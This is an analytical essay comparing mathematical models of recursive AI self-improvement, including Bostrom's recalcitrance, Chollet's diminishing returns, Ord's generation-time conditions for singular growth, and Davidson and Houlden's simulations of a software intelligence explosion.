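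Christiano also argued that history favours acceleration. Over the long run, technological progress looks more like a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, than an exponential. People who expect the growth rate to stop rising at 3% a year would have been wrong to expect the same at 0.3% or 0.03%. The steady growth of the last century, which Jones designed his model to explain, fits this pattern less well.

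Roth accepted part of the argument, agreeing that linear feedback is more plausible if breakthroughs multiply capability. He called this "a simple point that I hadn't thought about". The concession removes his reason for thinking α = 1 unnatural, but it does not show that discoveries in AI keep improving capability by the same percentage.

### Rising recalcitrance

Philosophers had discussed the same trade-off in different terms. Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

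dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If the AI works on itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, I. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2015) writes optimization power as aI + b, where aI comes from the AI and b from outside sources such as human researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant, k, then dI/dt = (aI + b)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially.

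Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence too:

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

When I is large, b and d hardly matter, so progress settles at a constant rate of a/c and continues forever. He expects recalcitrance to rise because a system finds the easy improvements first and then has to search for harder ones.

If a and b are 1, c is 0.1 and d is 10, intelligence rises by 0.2 a year at a level of 1, by 1 a year at 10, by 5 a year at 100 and by 9.1 a year at 1,000, and the rate never reaches 10. While intelligence is between 1 and 10, the rate stays within about 10% of the rate that constant recalcitrance would give. In that range, an observer with noisy measurements would have trouble telling exponential growth from growth that later becomes linear.

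If outside researchers contribute enough at the start, b/d is greater than a/c, and progress slows to its final speed instead of accelerating early on.

The variant produces a constant speed because it makes recalcitrance a linear function of intelligence. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to I^γ, and the AI supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, the feedback exponent is p = 1 − γ. When recalcitrance rises as the square root of intelligence, p is 1/2 and the absolute gains keep growing, but when it rises as the square, p is −1 and the gains shrink towards zero. Percentage growth accelerates only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom's formula is compatible with all of these outcomes, and he gave no units for its terms. Benthall says that the variant is not a decisive argument against an explosion.

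### Gains that shrink but never stop

Roth's and Benthall's models have no ceiling. Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) raised the possibility that diminishing returns would create one. Walsh wrote that an AI might improve itself an infinite number of times and still gain only a bounded amount overall, as happens when each gain is half the one before.

Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* that many series with shrinking terms have no upper bound. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose sum eventually passes every finite number. This refutes the claim that diminishing gains must add up to a finite total, but Walsh had said only that they could.

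The harmonic series also grows slowly. Its sum passes 10 after 12,367 terms and 20 after about 272 million. If an AI's capability followed this series and it made one discovery a day, it would need about 34 years to reach ten times its starting level and about 746,000 years to reach twenty times.

A self-improving AI would make discoveries faster as it improved. Suppose it starts at one discovery a day and its speed rises in proportion to its capability. It would reach ten times its starting capability in under four years, but going from ten times to twenty would take about 39,000 more. The sum of the first n terms in Yampolskiy's example is close to the logarithm of n, so the example is nearly the same as Roth's logarithmic case. The total has no limit, but it eventually grows so slowly that in practice it might as well have one.

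Yampolskiy also answered that the AI's discoveries might get better as it improves, so returns may not diminish at all. He called this "just as possible" as the alternative but gave no evidence that the two were equally likely. In an earlier paper he had expected diminishing returns to set in quickly, after a first phase of easy discoveries.

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a bounded model in which an AI rewrites its own code after each discovery. The total impact of its past discoveries determines how fast it makes the next one, but each discovery has less impact than the one before by a constant factor. The total therefore approaches a fixed limit, and so does the AI's speed. Discoveries then arrive at nearly equal intervals but keep getting smaller, so the rate of progress falls exponentially towards zero.

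Chollet acknowledged that progress might look exponential at first, if there were enough big discoveries to make. He also thought exponentially growing computing resources could keep progress linear.

The model predicts a slowdown because it assumes that the impact of each successive discovery shrinks by a constant factor. Gains that shrink this way have a finite sum, so the AI's level has a ceiling, which would stay the same even if the AI made infinitely many discoveries in a year. The argument therefore depends on whether impact really shrinks by a constant factor, an assumption Chollet supported with a simulation.

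Chollet simulated 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the remaining discoveries that offered the most total impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet interpreted this as an exponential decline.

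The simulation's figures fit a square-root law much better than a decline by a constant factor. If total impact rises as the square root of total effort, and the first researcher achieves 801, the second adds 332 and the third 255. If each researcher's impact instead fell by a constant factor, the drop from 801 for the first to 310 for the second would put the third at 120, half of what the simulation produced. The set-up should produce roughly the square-root pattern until the researchers have collected about two thirds of the available impact.

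Square-root returns correspond to Roth's case of α = 1/2. An AI drawing on Chollet's pool of discoveries would therefore progress at a roughly constant speed for most of the way and slow down only as the pool ran out. Chollet recognised that new fields can enlarge the pool, but argued that finding new fields gets harder in the same way. He had no data on either point, and asked readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

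### Intelligence and its surroundings

In a widely discussed 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He held that the environment, not the brain, currently limits what people can do, so a better brain alone would gain little. He also pointed out that civilisation as a whole has long been improving itself. Florent Crivello quotes him in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* as saying that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, and that in practice their progress tends to be linear or S-shaped.

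Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems. He pointed out that children who grow up outside human society do not acquire language or other human abilities, and he doubted that a human brain could learn to control the body of an octopus.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky used coin flips to show why the theorem has little bearing on AI. One method always gives heads a 73% probability, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. A more general method, Laplace's rule, estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the first method on that coin, and it adapts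 to any other fixed bias. A person is more general still. For a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip correctly.

The theorem gives equal weight to every possible sequence, and almost all of them have no pattern. The real world does have patterns, so some methods work better than others across real problems. Yudkowsky gave the example that people can work on the Moon and octopuses can't.

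The example also weakens another of Benthall's arguments. Benthall identified four ways an AI could get better at prediction. It could compute more accurately, compute faster, start from better assumptions or obtain better data. Accuracy can't exceed that of a perfect calculation, and the hardware limits speed. He thought an AI has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions, because by definition it didn't learn them from evidence. Better data requires contact with the world. He concluded that an AI could not improve its predictions much by changing only itself.

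But the person who spots the repeating pattern uses a better method than Laplace's rule on the same data. An AI that designs its successor can test different methods on past problems and build in the one that works best. Benthall does not estimate how far current systems are below the limits on accuracy and speed. His point about data is stronger, since a system that needs new observations of the world has to wait for them.

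Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, against the claim that intelligence depends on an inherited culture. Human Go masters learn from many past games and from playing other experts, and the original AlphaGo also started from human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started without human games, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky argued that human civilisation also taught itself, so there is no obvious reason why only people could teach themselves general problem-solving.

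Go, however, is an unusually favourable case, because a program can simulate the whole game perfectly and determine immediately who has won. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, makes this objection in *State of play of AI progress* (2025), an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He notes that the systems that went furthest beyond human performance trained in environments that contained only the task. AI research is open-ended and has no such simple test of success.

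Chollet's argument about the environment matters to the extent that research depends on slow outside feedback, because a machine could then become cleverer without making discoveries correspondingly faster. The argument does not establish that the feedback exponent is below 1, since civilisation's progress came from people whose brains stayed about the same, whereas an AI's researchers would improve along with its tools.

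### Thorstad and Newman on obstacles

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes Good's claim, which he reads as a prediction that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, a single essential component of AI that resists rapid improvement may become a bottleneck for the whole system. Thorstad also argues that physical and financial constraints tighten as technology advances. For example, fitting ever more transistors into the same space gets harder, costs more and takes more energy.

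His remaining argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. Taken at face value, this result means that performance grows logarithmically with hardware, as in Roth's pessimistic case, and that a self-improving AI would soon nearly stop improving.

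That conclusion holds only if performance on the chosen scale measures the AI's ability to do research. Gains that look linear on one scale can be exponential on another, as with Elo ratings in chess. Applying the finding to the feedback loop requires knowing how much faster research goes when performance rises by one point. If each point speeds research up by a fixed percentage, the returns in research speed need not diminish, even if the returns in points do.

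Yampolskiy reasonably replies to Walsh that physical limits exist but may be so far away that progress would look like an explosion long before reaching them. This reply applies equally to Thorstad. The bottleneck argument is harder to dismiss, because a component that improves slowly can hold back progress at any level of capability.

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, took a milder position in an online debate about Davidson's earlier model of AI progress. Davidson had put the chance of a software-only singularity at about 65%. Newman agreed that the loop might accelerate, but objected to people treating this as inevitable. He summed up his doubts in the maxim that everything is harder and takes longer than expected, even after allowing for this.

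Newman also had more specific reasons. Organisations would take time to adapt to AI researchers. The tasks left for people might be the most difficult ones, which only senior researchers can do, so automating the rest would not free many people who could help with them. Text written by people would become less useful as training data once AI approached the human level. Beyond that level, there is no existing example to prove that much higher intelligence is practical.

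Newman compared the possible difficulty of increasing intelligence to spaceflight. Each equal increase in a rocket's final speed multiplies the required ratio of fuel to payload, so speed grows roughly with the logarithm of that ratio. If the Earth were moderately larger, reaching orbit would be nearly impossible. He suggested only that intelligence might follow a similar logarithmic law.

Another comparison was with successful companies, which can reinvest their profits to grow, yet none has taken over the world this way. Other participants replied that firms stop growing for reasons that may not apply to AI, such as competition law and the inefficiency of each added layer of management. One of them also thought that the East India Company had come close to taking over the world.

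The most detailed reply came from a commenter who worked at OpenAI. He accepted Newman's maxim and said that AI work had recently taken longer than he expected, but he doubted that progress would get much harder just above the human level. He argued that humans did not evolve to be more and more intelligent until no further improvement was possible. Mathematicians generate their own training material by proposing and checking proofs, and a large community of AI systems might do the same. Even if the quality of thinking did not improve, a million copies of the best human experts thinking a hundred times faster would in practice count as superintelligence.

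This reply is convincing as an argument against a ceiling near the human level, but weaker on the rate of progress. A million fast experts would produce an enormous amount of research, but whether progress would keep speeding up still depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert has given the most recent version of the case, based on his experience of building language models. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he accepts that AI is already central to AI development, expects rapid progress, and believes that AI has mostly met his definition of artificial general intelligence. But he rejects the idea of a fast takeoff, which he thinks would require a closed loop of self-improvement that amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency.

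Lambert borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. According to this idea, the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Lambert identifies three sources of friction in building AI models.

- **Narrow research tasks.** AI agents are good at optimising a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. A lower error does not guarantee a more useful model. Leading researchers have to improve many things at once without damaging others, and Lambert puts over 90% of the difficulty of the final training stages in the last 1–3% of performance.
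- **Duplicated effort.** Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. A researcher who directs three or four agents gains a great deal, but few people can find useful work for thirty or forty every day, and fewer still for three or four hundred.
- **Control of resources.** People decide who gets computing power worth billions of dollars. Lambert considers this a minor brake on the pace of improvement, but a reason to doubt that companies would leave an AI to run the whole process alone.

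Lambert cites the field of AutoML as a precedent for his scepticism about narrow tasks. When he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, AutoML was supposed to automate the search for better model designs, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but sees no simple way to move from automating engineering and small experiments to discovering new approaches.

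The duplication argument corresponds to a low λ, which can still allow the loop to accelerate. With λ at 0.5, it accelerates as long as β is below 0.5. Lambert makes the stronger claim that the gains from extra agents saturate. In that case λ falls towards zero, p approaches 1 − β, and the growth rate declines even if ideas get harder to find only slowly.

Lambert forecasts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but does not say which quantity he expects to grow linearly. What Lambert calls lossy self-improvement would still count as recursive self-improvement under Ord's broad definition.

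Lambert's 2025 essay, which made many of the same points, criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research becomes many times faster within a few years. Lambert objected that machine learning research is messy and depends on intuition about data, so easier coding and faster computation would not speed it up that much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Interconnects that the scenario already allowed for this. It assumed that AI systems that only automate coding would speed up research fivefold, which he would lower to about threefold. The larger multipliers come later, from systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy parts.

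The scenario also assumes heavy losses from working in parallel. According to Greenblatt, a company in the scenario has the equivalent of about eight million AI workers, but they speed up research by a factor of only 25. Evidence that a thousand agents do far less than a thousand times the work of one therefore doesn't contradict the scenario. The losses would have to be even larger than it assumes to rule out a fast takeoff.

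Greenblatt and Lambert differ most on how long it would take to go from AI systems that are excellent coders to ones that are excellent researchers. Greenblatt guessed that people without AI help would need three to ten years, because the field had gone from early image-recognition networks to GPT-4 in about ten. He suggested training AI systems to predict the results of experiments and rewarding them for small-scale ideas that work. Lambert expects such training to sharpen known skills without producing the judgment that leads to new methods. Greenblatt agreed that this was a large unknown.

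Lambert and Greenblatt also drew different conclusions from how companies spend their computing power. Lambert argued that if a feedback loop made extra research worth the computing power it used, companies would put far more of their chips into research and fewer into serving customers. Greenblatt accepted this as some evidence that returns were modest at present. But he noted that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance was falling by a factor of roughly 9 to 40 each year. If automated researchers made it fall much faster, the savings would quickly cover the cost of the chips they used, so current budgets are weak evidence about returns after full automation.

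Lambert's other argument for saturation relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If people must do 10% of the work and machines do the rest instantly, the whole job goes only ten times faster. If the human share is 1%, the limit is a hundred times. A reader of Interconnects asked him whether this limit was permanent or "just today's bottleneck". A commenter on Roth's post had raised the same issue in 2018, and argued that the limit disappears once the human share reaches zero. He also gave the best reason to expect this to take a long time, the folk rule that the last 10% of a job takes 90% of the work.

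## The case for a large but finite acceleration

A round of self-improvement takes time even when people do none of the research, because an AI has to find an improvement, test it and build it into a working system before that system can begin the next round. Ord's analysis centres on this delay. He concludes that progress could speed up enormously, and for a while grow faster than any exponential, but that it probably would not follow a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date.

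### A test for singular growth

Ord first considers a loop that runs continuously. He replaces the power law with dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays above zero. At level A, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives the date at which capability becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular, meaning capability becomes infinite at a finite date, if and only if the integral is finite. Super-exponential growth only requires the growth rate f(A)/A to eventually exceed every fixed level, which is a weaker condition.

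Under the power law, every p above 1 passes both tests. With A₀ = 1, the integral has the finite value 1/(k(p − 1)). The equation dA/dt = kA log A, Ord's example of growth that is super-exponential but never singular, passes only one of the tests. The time needed to reach level A is proportional to log(log A), which rises without limit as A grows.

Suppose k is 0.1 and capability starts at e, about 2.7, so that it initially grows at 10% a year. It reaches a million after 26 years, a trillion after 33 and 10^100 after 54. Squaring capability takes about seven years at any level. If the equation has another factor of log A, so that dA/dt = kA(log A)², capability becomes infinite in ten years from the same start.

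Ord suggests that the first equation might arise if there are A AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. He admits that the conditions are narrow, since duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth below this range. If real feedback loops ran continuously, he would consider the case of little importance.

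### Rounds that take time

Feedback loops in AI research run in steps that can each last months. The howl of a microphone placed too close to a speaker also builds in steps, but they are too short to hear. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap.

To model this, Ord lets each round add an amount that depends on the capability at its start:

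A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Suppose an AI improves in rounds, and each round adds f(A) to its capability A. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about ten trillion in six rounds. If growth is continuous instead, with dA/dt = A², capability becomes infinite at time 1. If each round lasts one unit of time, the version with rounds has only reached 2 by then. As long as rounds never get shorter than some minimum length, no choice of f can make capability infinite by any date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount.

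Growth can therefore be singular only if the generation time, the length of a round, shrinks towards zero. Ord proves exactly how fast it has to shrink. Call the length of the nth round T(n) and the gain from it ΔA(n). Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + ... have a finite sum, and
- the gains ΔA(1) + ΔA(2) + ΔA(3) + ... have an infinite sum.

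If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If the times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

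Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord shows this with two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. But the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., have no finite sum, so growth is not singular. In the second loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. Those times add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains add up to infinity, so growth is singular.

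The two loops also show that we can infer little about observable progress from calling a loop "singular". The second loop becomes infinite after a century of improvement, but its gains add up to only about 1,050 one day before that point and about 2,200 one second before it. Most people would find the first loop far more explosive, although it never becomes infinite.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier found the same dividing line for AI systems that design faster computers, using an improved version of Solomonoff's halving model. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first and growth is not singular, but growth is singular if the nth generation is n² times as fast.

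A falling doubling time does not show that generations are getting shorter. In the loop that adds A² each round, every round is equally long, but the doubling time falls towards zero because each round contains more and more doublings. Human population growth also sped up without a matching fall in generation time, since people still needed many years to grow up and have children. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later training on tasks with checkable answers.

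### Phases of an explosion

Some loops in AI already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Designing a better method for the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to current chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord argues that the fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if the slower parts stayed the same. AI could shorten the slow loops considerably, but each probably has some minimum length.

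If rounds of self-improvement reach a minimum length and each still improves capability by the same percentage, capability settles into fast exponential growth. Ord finds this plausible and describes four phases.

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
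3. Rounds stop getting shorter, and capability grows exponentially at a machine pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

For example, suppose the first round takes a year, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and every round raises capability by half. With no minimum round length, capability becomes infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, capability stays finite but still grows enormously. Rounds shrink to a month after a little over nine years, when capability is about 17,000 times its starting level. At year ten it is about 650,000 times the starting level, and it then grows 130-fold a year until it reaches a ceiling.

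The third phase assumes that the percentage gain per round stays constant. If each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would remain super-exponential after the rounds stopped shortening. If the percentage gains shrank, growth would slow before capability came near any ceiling. If each round added only a fixed amount, capability would rise in a straight line. A minimum generation time is enough to rule out singular growth, but the gain per round determines whether acceleration continues.

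### Retraining

The training run is the most obvious delay in current AI development. Many improvements to training methods help only after a developer has trained a new model with them, and in early 2025 a leading model took about three months to train. Tom Davidson examines this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note.

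Davidson begins with a loop that would accelerate if training took no time. His median estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve the training time, which they can do by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of training a better one. The pace then doubles after about six software doublings, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

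In the power law, p is 1.2 if the pace doubles after five doublings of software, and 1.17 if it doubles after six. Retraining has a larger effect on faster loops. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the number to two and lowers p from 2 to 1.5. But retraining adds only one doubling, and p stays above 1 for any finite number of doublings, so on this analysis retraining slows the acceleration without stopping it.

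Davidson assumes that developers can keep halving training time by spreading the work across more chips, and acknowledges that retraining could slow the loop much more if they can't. Ord also expects training time to reach a lower limit, which would end the singular growth that these equations produce. But that limit might matter only late in the process. In Davidson's analysis, the pace of progress doubles each time the training run halves, so progress is 90 times as fast as at the start by the time a 90-day run takes one day.

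Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over research suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. Half the computing power goes to research and half to continuous retraining, and software progress starts at about ten times the pace of early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
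|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. The delay is greater than in the first analysis because the first analysis assumes developers have been shortening their training runs all along. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if runs still take about three months when AI takes over the research.

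Even the spreadsheet may overestimate the acceleration, because it assumes that each day of training builds on all earlier training and the AI is never retrained from scratch. But it leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better tools or ways to run an existing model more cheaply.

### Data and chips

Good training data may also take longer to produce as AI improves. Developers get it from the internet, paid experts and exercises based on human-written software. An AI above human level would have to create better data than people can supply. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, this would slow an explosion but not stop it.

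Making better chips and building more of them takes longer than improving software, but the returns appear to be higher. Forethought estimates that returns to research, r, are about 1 for software and comfortably above 1 for chip technology. It is most confident that they exceed 1 for chip production, where robots would have to build the factories. It gives rough odds of 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production that the loop could sustain acceleration by itself if people did nothing to slow it. The odds rise to about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three, because the returns from loops that run together add up.

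These odds are judgements, and Forethought notes that the three estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. For example, if greater intelligence did not help much with research, all three loops would be weaker. Otherwise, including hardware would make a long acceleration more likely, but part of it would depend on how quickly factories could be built.

### Kinds of ceiling

Forethought treats accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve, since returns must eventually fall as a system approaches its physical limits. The height at which the curve flattens determines how far an intelligence explosion could go. Ord notes that people sometimes tacitly assume the explosion would end only at the greatest possible intelligence, and he lists several points at which it might stop sooner.

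- **Resources.** A mind that used the energy of a whole galaxy might be more capable than one that used a single star, but spreading beyond the solar system takes a very long time.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible program for the same chips.
- **Training data.** An otherwise brilliant system could lack skills that nobody has written down.
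- **The starting system.** The first AI in the chain may have flaws that prevent its successors from getting even this far.

Intelligence itself may also have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels. A loop that used up the gains possible with one kind of neural network would look finished, but it could start again if someone found a better kind of program.

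### Simulating the size of an explosion

Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of a software intelligence explosion in the 2025 Forethought report that introduced their falling-returns ceiling. They defined full automation as replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They assumed that computing power stays constant and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks. The results depend mainly on three uncertain inputs.

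The first input is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once the automated researchers start work. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress about five times as fast, with answers from 2 to 20. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so this implies a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the figure was 28. A simple economic model gives 15. From these and other estimates, Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

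The second input is the returns to research, after an allowance for the fixed supply of computing power. Acceleration requires a value above 1. The calculation starts at 1.4, an estimate by the research organisation Epoch for software that recognises images. Davidson and Houlden double this because better training methods make AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run, and raise it again, to about 4, for improvements made after the main training run. They then make three reductions:

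- to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing;
- to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get ever larger computers on which to find new kinds of improvement;
- to 1.2, because software would be closer to its limits by the time AI automated the research.

Davidson and Houlden's range is 0.4 to 3.6, and the median is close enough to the tipping point for a single adjustment to decide the outcome. Without the doubling for greater capability, for instance, the same steps would give 0.6, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. Their separate estimate from efficiency gains alone was between 1 and 2, but it left out the three reductions.

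The third input is how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. The report assumes that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 computing operations to train, compared with about 10^24 for a human brain's lifetime of learning. AI training could then become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, the report gives a range of 100 to 1 million times.

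Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far AI could go beyond human learning:

- 10 to 100,000 times from more training, since a human life is short relative to the size of the brain;
- 3 to 10 times from studying only relevant material;
- 3 to 300 times from better material;
- 3 to 100 times from escaping the brain's physical constraints;
- 3 to 10 times from combining the advantages of different people;
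- 3 to 30 times from a better learning algorithm;
- 3 to 10 times from better coordination between minds.

Multiplying these factors gives a range of about 10^4 to 10^14. The top was lowered to 10^10 because 10^14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning raises the range to 10^6 to 10^16. The computing power and efficiency of AI training had together been growing about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

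The simulation draws values at random from these ranges and from a smaller range for how much parallel researchers get in each other's way. It gives a probability of about 57% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 18% that more than ten years would. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came three years after ChatGPT. Any growth in computing power would add to this progress.

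Davidson and Houlden also tested two variations. Including the time needed to retrain models hardly changed the results. Having AI gradually take over the research left the chance of three years' progress at about 60% but raised the chance of ten years' progress to 32%. That version starts earlier, when returns are higher and the limits are further away.

### How much the ceiling matters

With the median inputs, the feedback exponent p starts at 1.05, just high enough for progress to accelerate. The first doubling of software takes about 11 days, and the next few each take about 3% less time than the one before. If returns stayed constant, the rate of progress would become infinite after 11 months. In the simulation, returns fall as software approaches its limits, and drop below 1 after about 15 doublings. As a result, the loop produces about 4.4 years of progress in its first year and roughly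 1.5 in its second.

The table applies the simulation's rules to the median inputs and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Low value | Progress in first year | High value | Progress in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1.1 years | 32 | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research | 0.6 | 1.5 years | 2.4 | 10 years |
| Distance to limits | 6 years | 3.4 years | 16 years | 5.2 years |

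One could object that the figures for the limits are arbitrary. The estimate includes no reason why a better learning algorithm could be at most 30 times as good as the brain's, rather than 300 or three million times. The known physical limits on computation hardly narrow the range. Putting such guesses into a simulation can make the final probabilities look better supported than they are.

Davidson and Houlden largely accept this. They say that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork, that the remaining uncertainty is massive and that nobody should trust the exact numbers. Their one reason against much higher limits is that even their current range implies far larger gains in training efficiency than anyone has recorded. The best-documented example is a hundredfold gain over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. That record is weak evidence about a ceiling, because it covers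 a short period in which humans did the research.

The objection casts more doubt on one main result, the low probability of more than ten years of progress in one year, than on the other, the chance of more than three. That low probability depends heavily on how far away the limits are, which nobody knows how to measure. If returns were 2.4, moving the limits from 11 years of progress away to 30 would raise progress in the first year from 10 years to about 27. The chance of more than three years depends mostly on the initial speed-up and the returns. If the limits were 30 years away and the other inputs stayed at their medians, the first year would bring about 6.7 years of progress, compared with 4.4 in the original case, and both figures are above three.

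The acceleration also depends on how returns fall as software approaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden assume a steady decline, but say this could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might drop early if there isn't enough computing power for large experiments, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit. In the second case, with median inputs and the same limit, the loop would make about ten years of progress in just over ten months.

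## How quickly the gain per discovery shrinks

In Alexander's forecast, every discovery speeds up the AI by the same percentage. In Roth's, each discovery helps less than the one before, and in Chollet's, the later ones help so little that the AI reaches a ceiling. The forecasts differ mostly in how much they assume the hundredth discovery helps compared with the first. A single model that lets this assumption vary can reproduce all three.

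### Schedules of gains

Suppose an AI makes its first discovery after 9 days, and its nth discovery multiplies its research speed by 1 + g_n. The number g_n is the gain per discovery, so a g_n of 0.1 means 10% faster research. After n discoveries the speed, compared with the start, is

S_n = (1 + g_1)(1 + g_2) ... (1 + g_n)

and the next discovery takes 9/S_n days. Research speed plays the part of capability. Every discovery takes the same amount of research, so in this model harder ideas appear as smaller gains and not as extra work.

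If every gain is 10%, each wait is 1/1.1 of the last and the waits add up to 99 days. This is Alexander's case.

If the gains shrink as 1/n (100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on), the speed after n discoveries is 2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × ... × (n + 1)/n, which equals n + 1. Every discovery therefore adds the same amount of speed. The waits for the first four discoveries are 9, 4.5, 3 and 2.25 days, and the total wait grows without limit, but slowly. The first hundred discoveries take about 47 days and the first thousand about 67. Speed grows exponentially, rising tenfold roughly every three weeks.

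Gains of 2/n also shrink with each discovery, from 200% to 100%, 67% and 50%. But the speed rises to 3, 6, 10 and then 15 times its starting value, so the wait for each discovery falls from 9 days to 3, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The first N discoveries take 18N/(N + 1) days in total, which stays below 18 however large N is, so infinitely many discoveries fit into 18 days.

If the nth discovery raises speed by a fraction 1/(2n), speed grows roughly as the square root of the number of discoveries. Growth over time is then linear, with the AI gaining about 7% of its starting speed each day. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, speed levels off about 21% above the start. Discoveries keep arriving every seven and a half days, but the speed they add shrinks toward zero.

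| Gain from the nth discovery | Speed after 100 discoveries | Days for 100 | Days for 1,000 | Long-run growth of speed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 13,781 | 99 | 99 | infinite on day 99 | 2 |
| 2/n | 5,151 | 17.8 | 18 | infinite on day 18 | 3/2 |
| 1/n | 101 | 47 | 67 | exponential | 1 |
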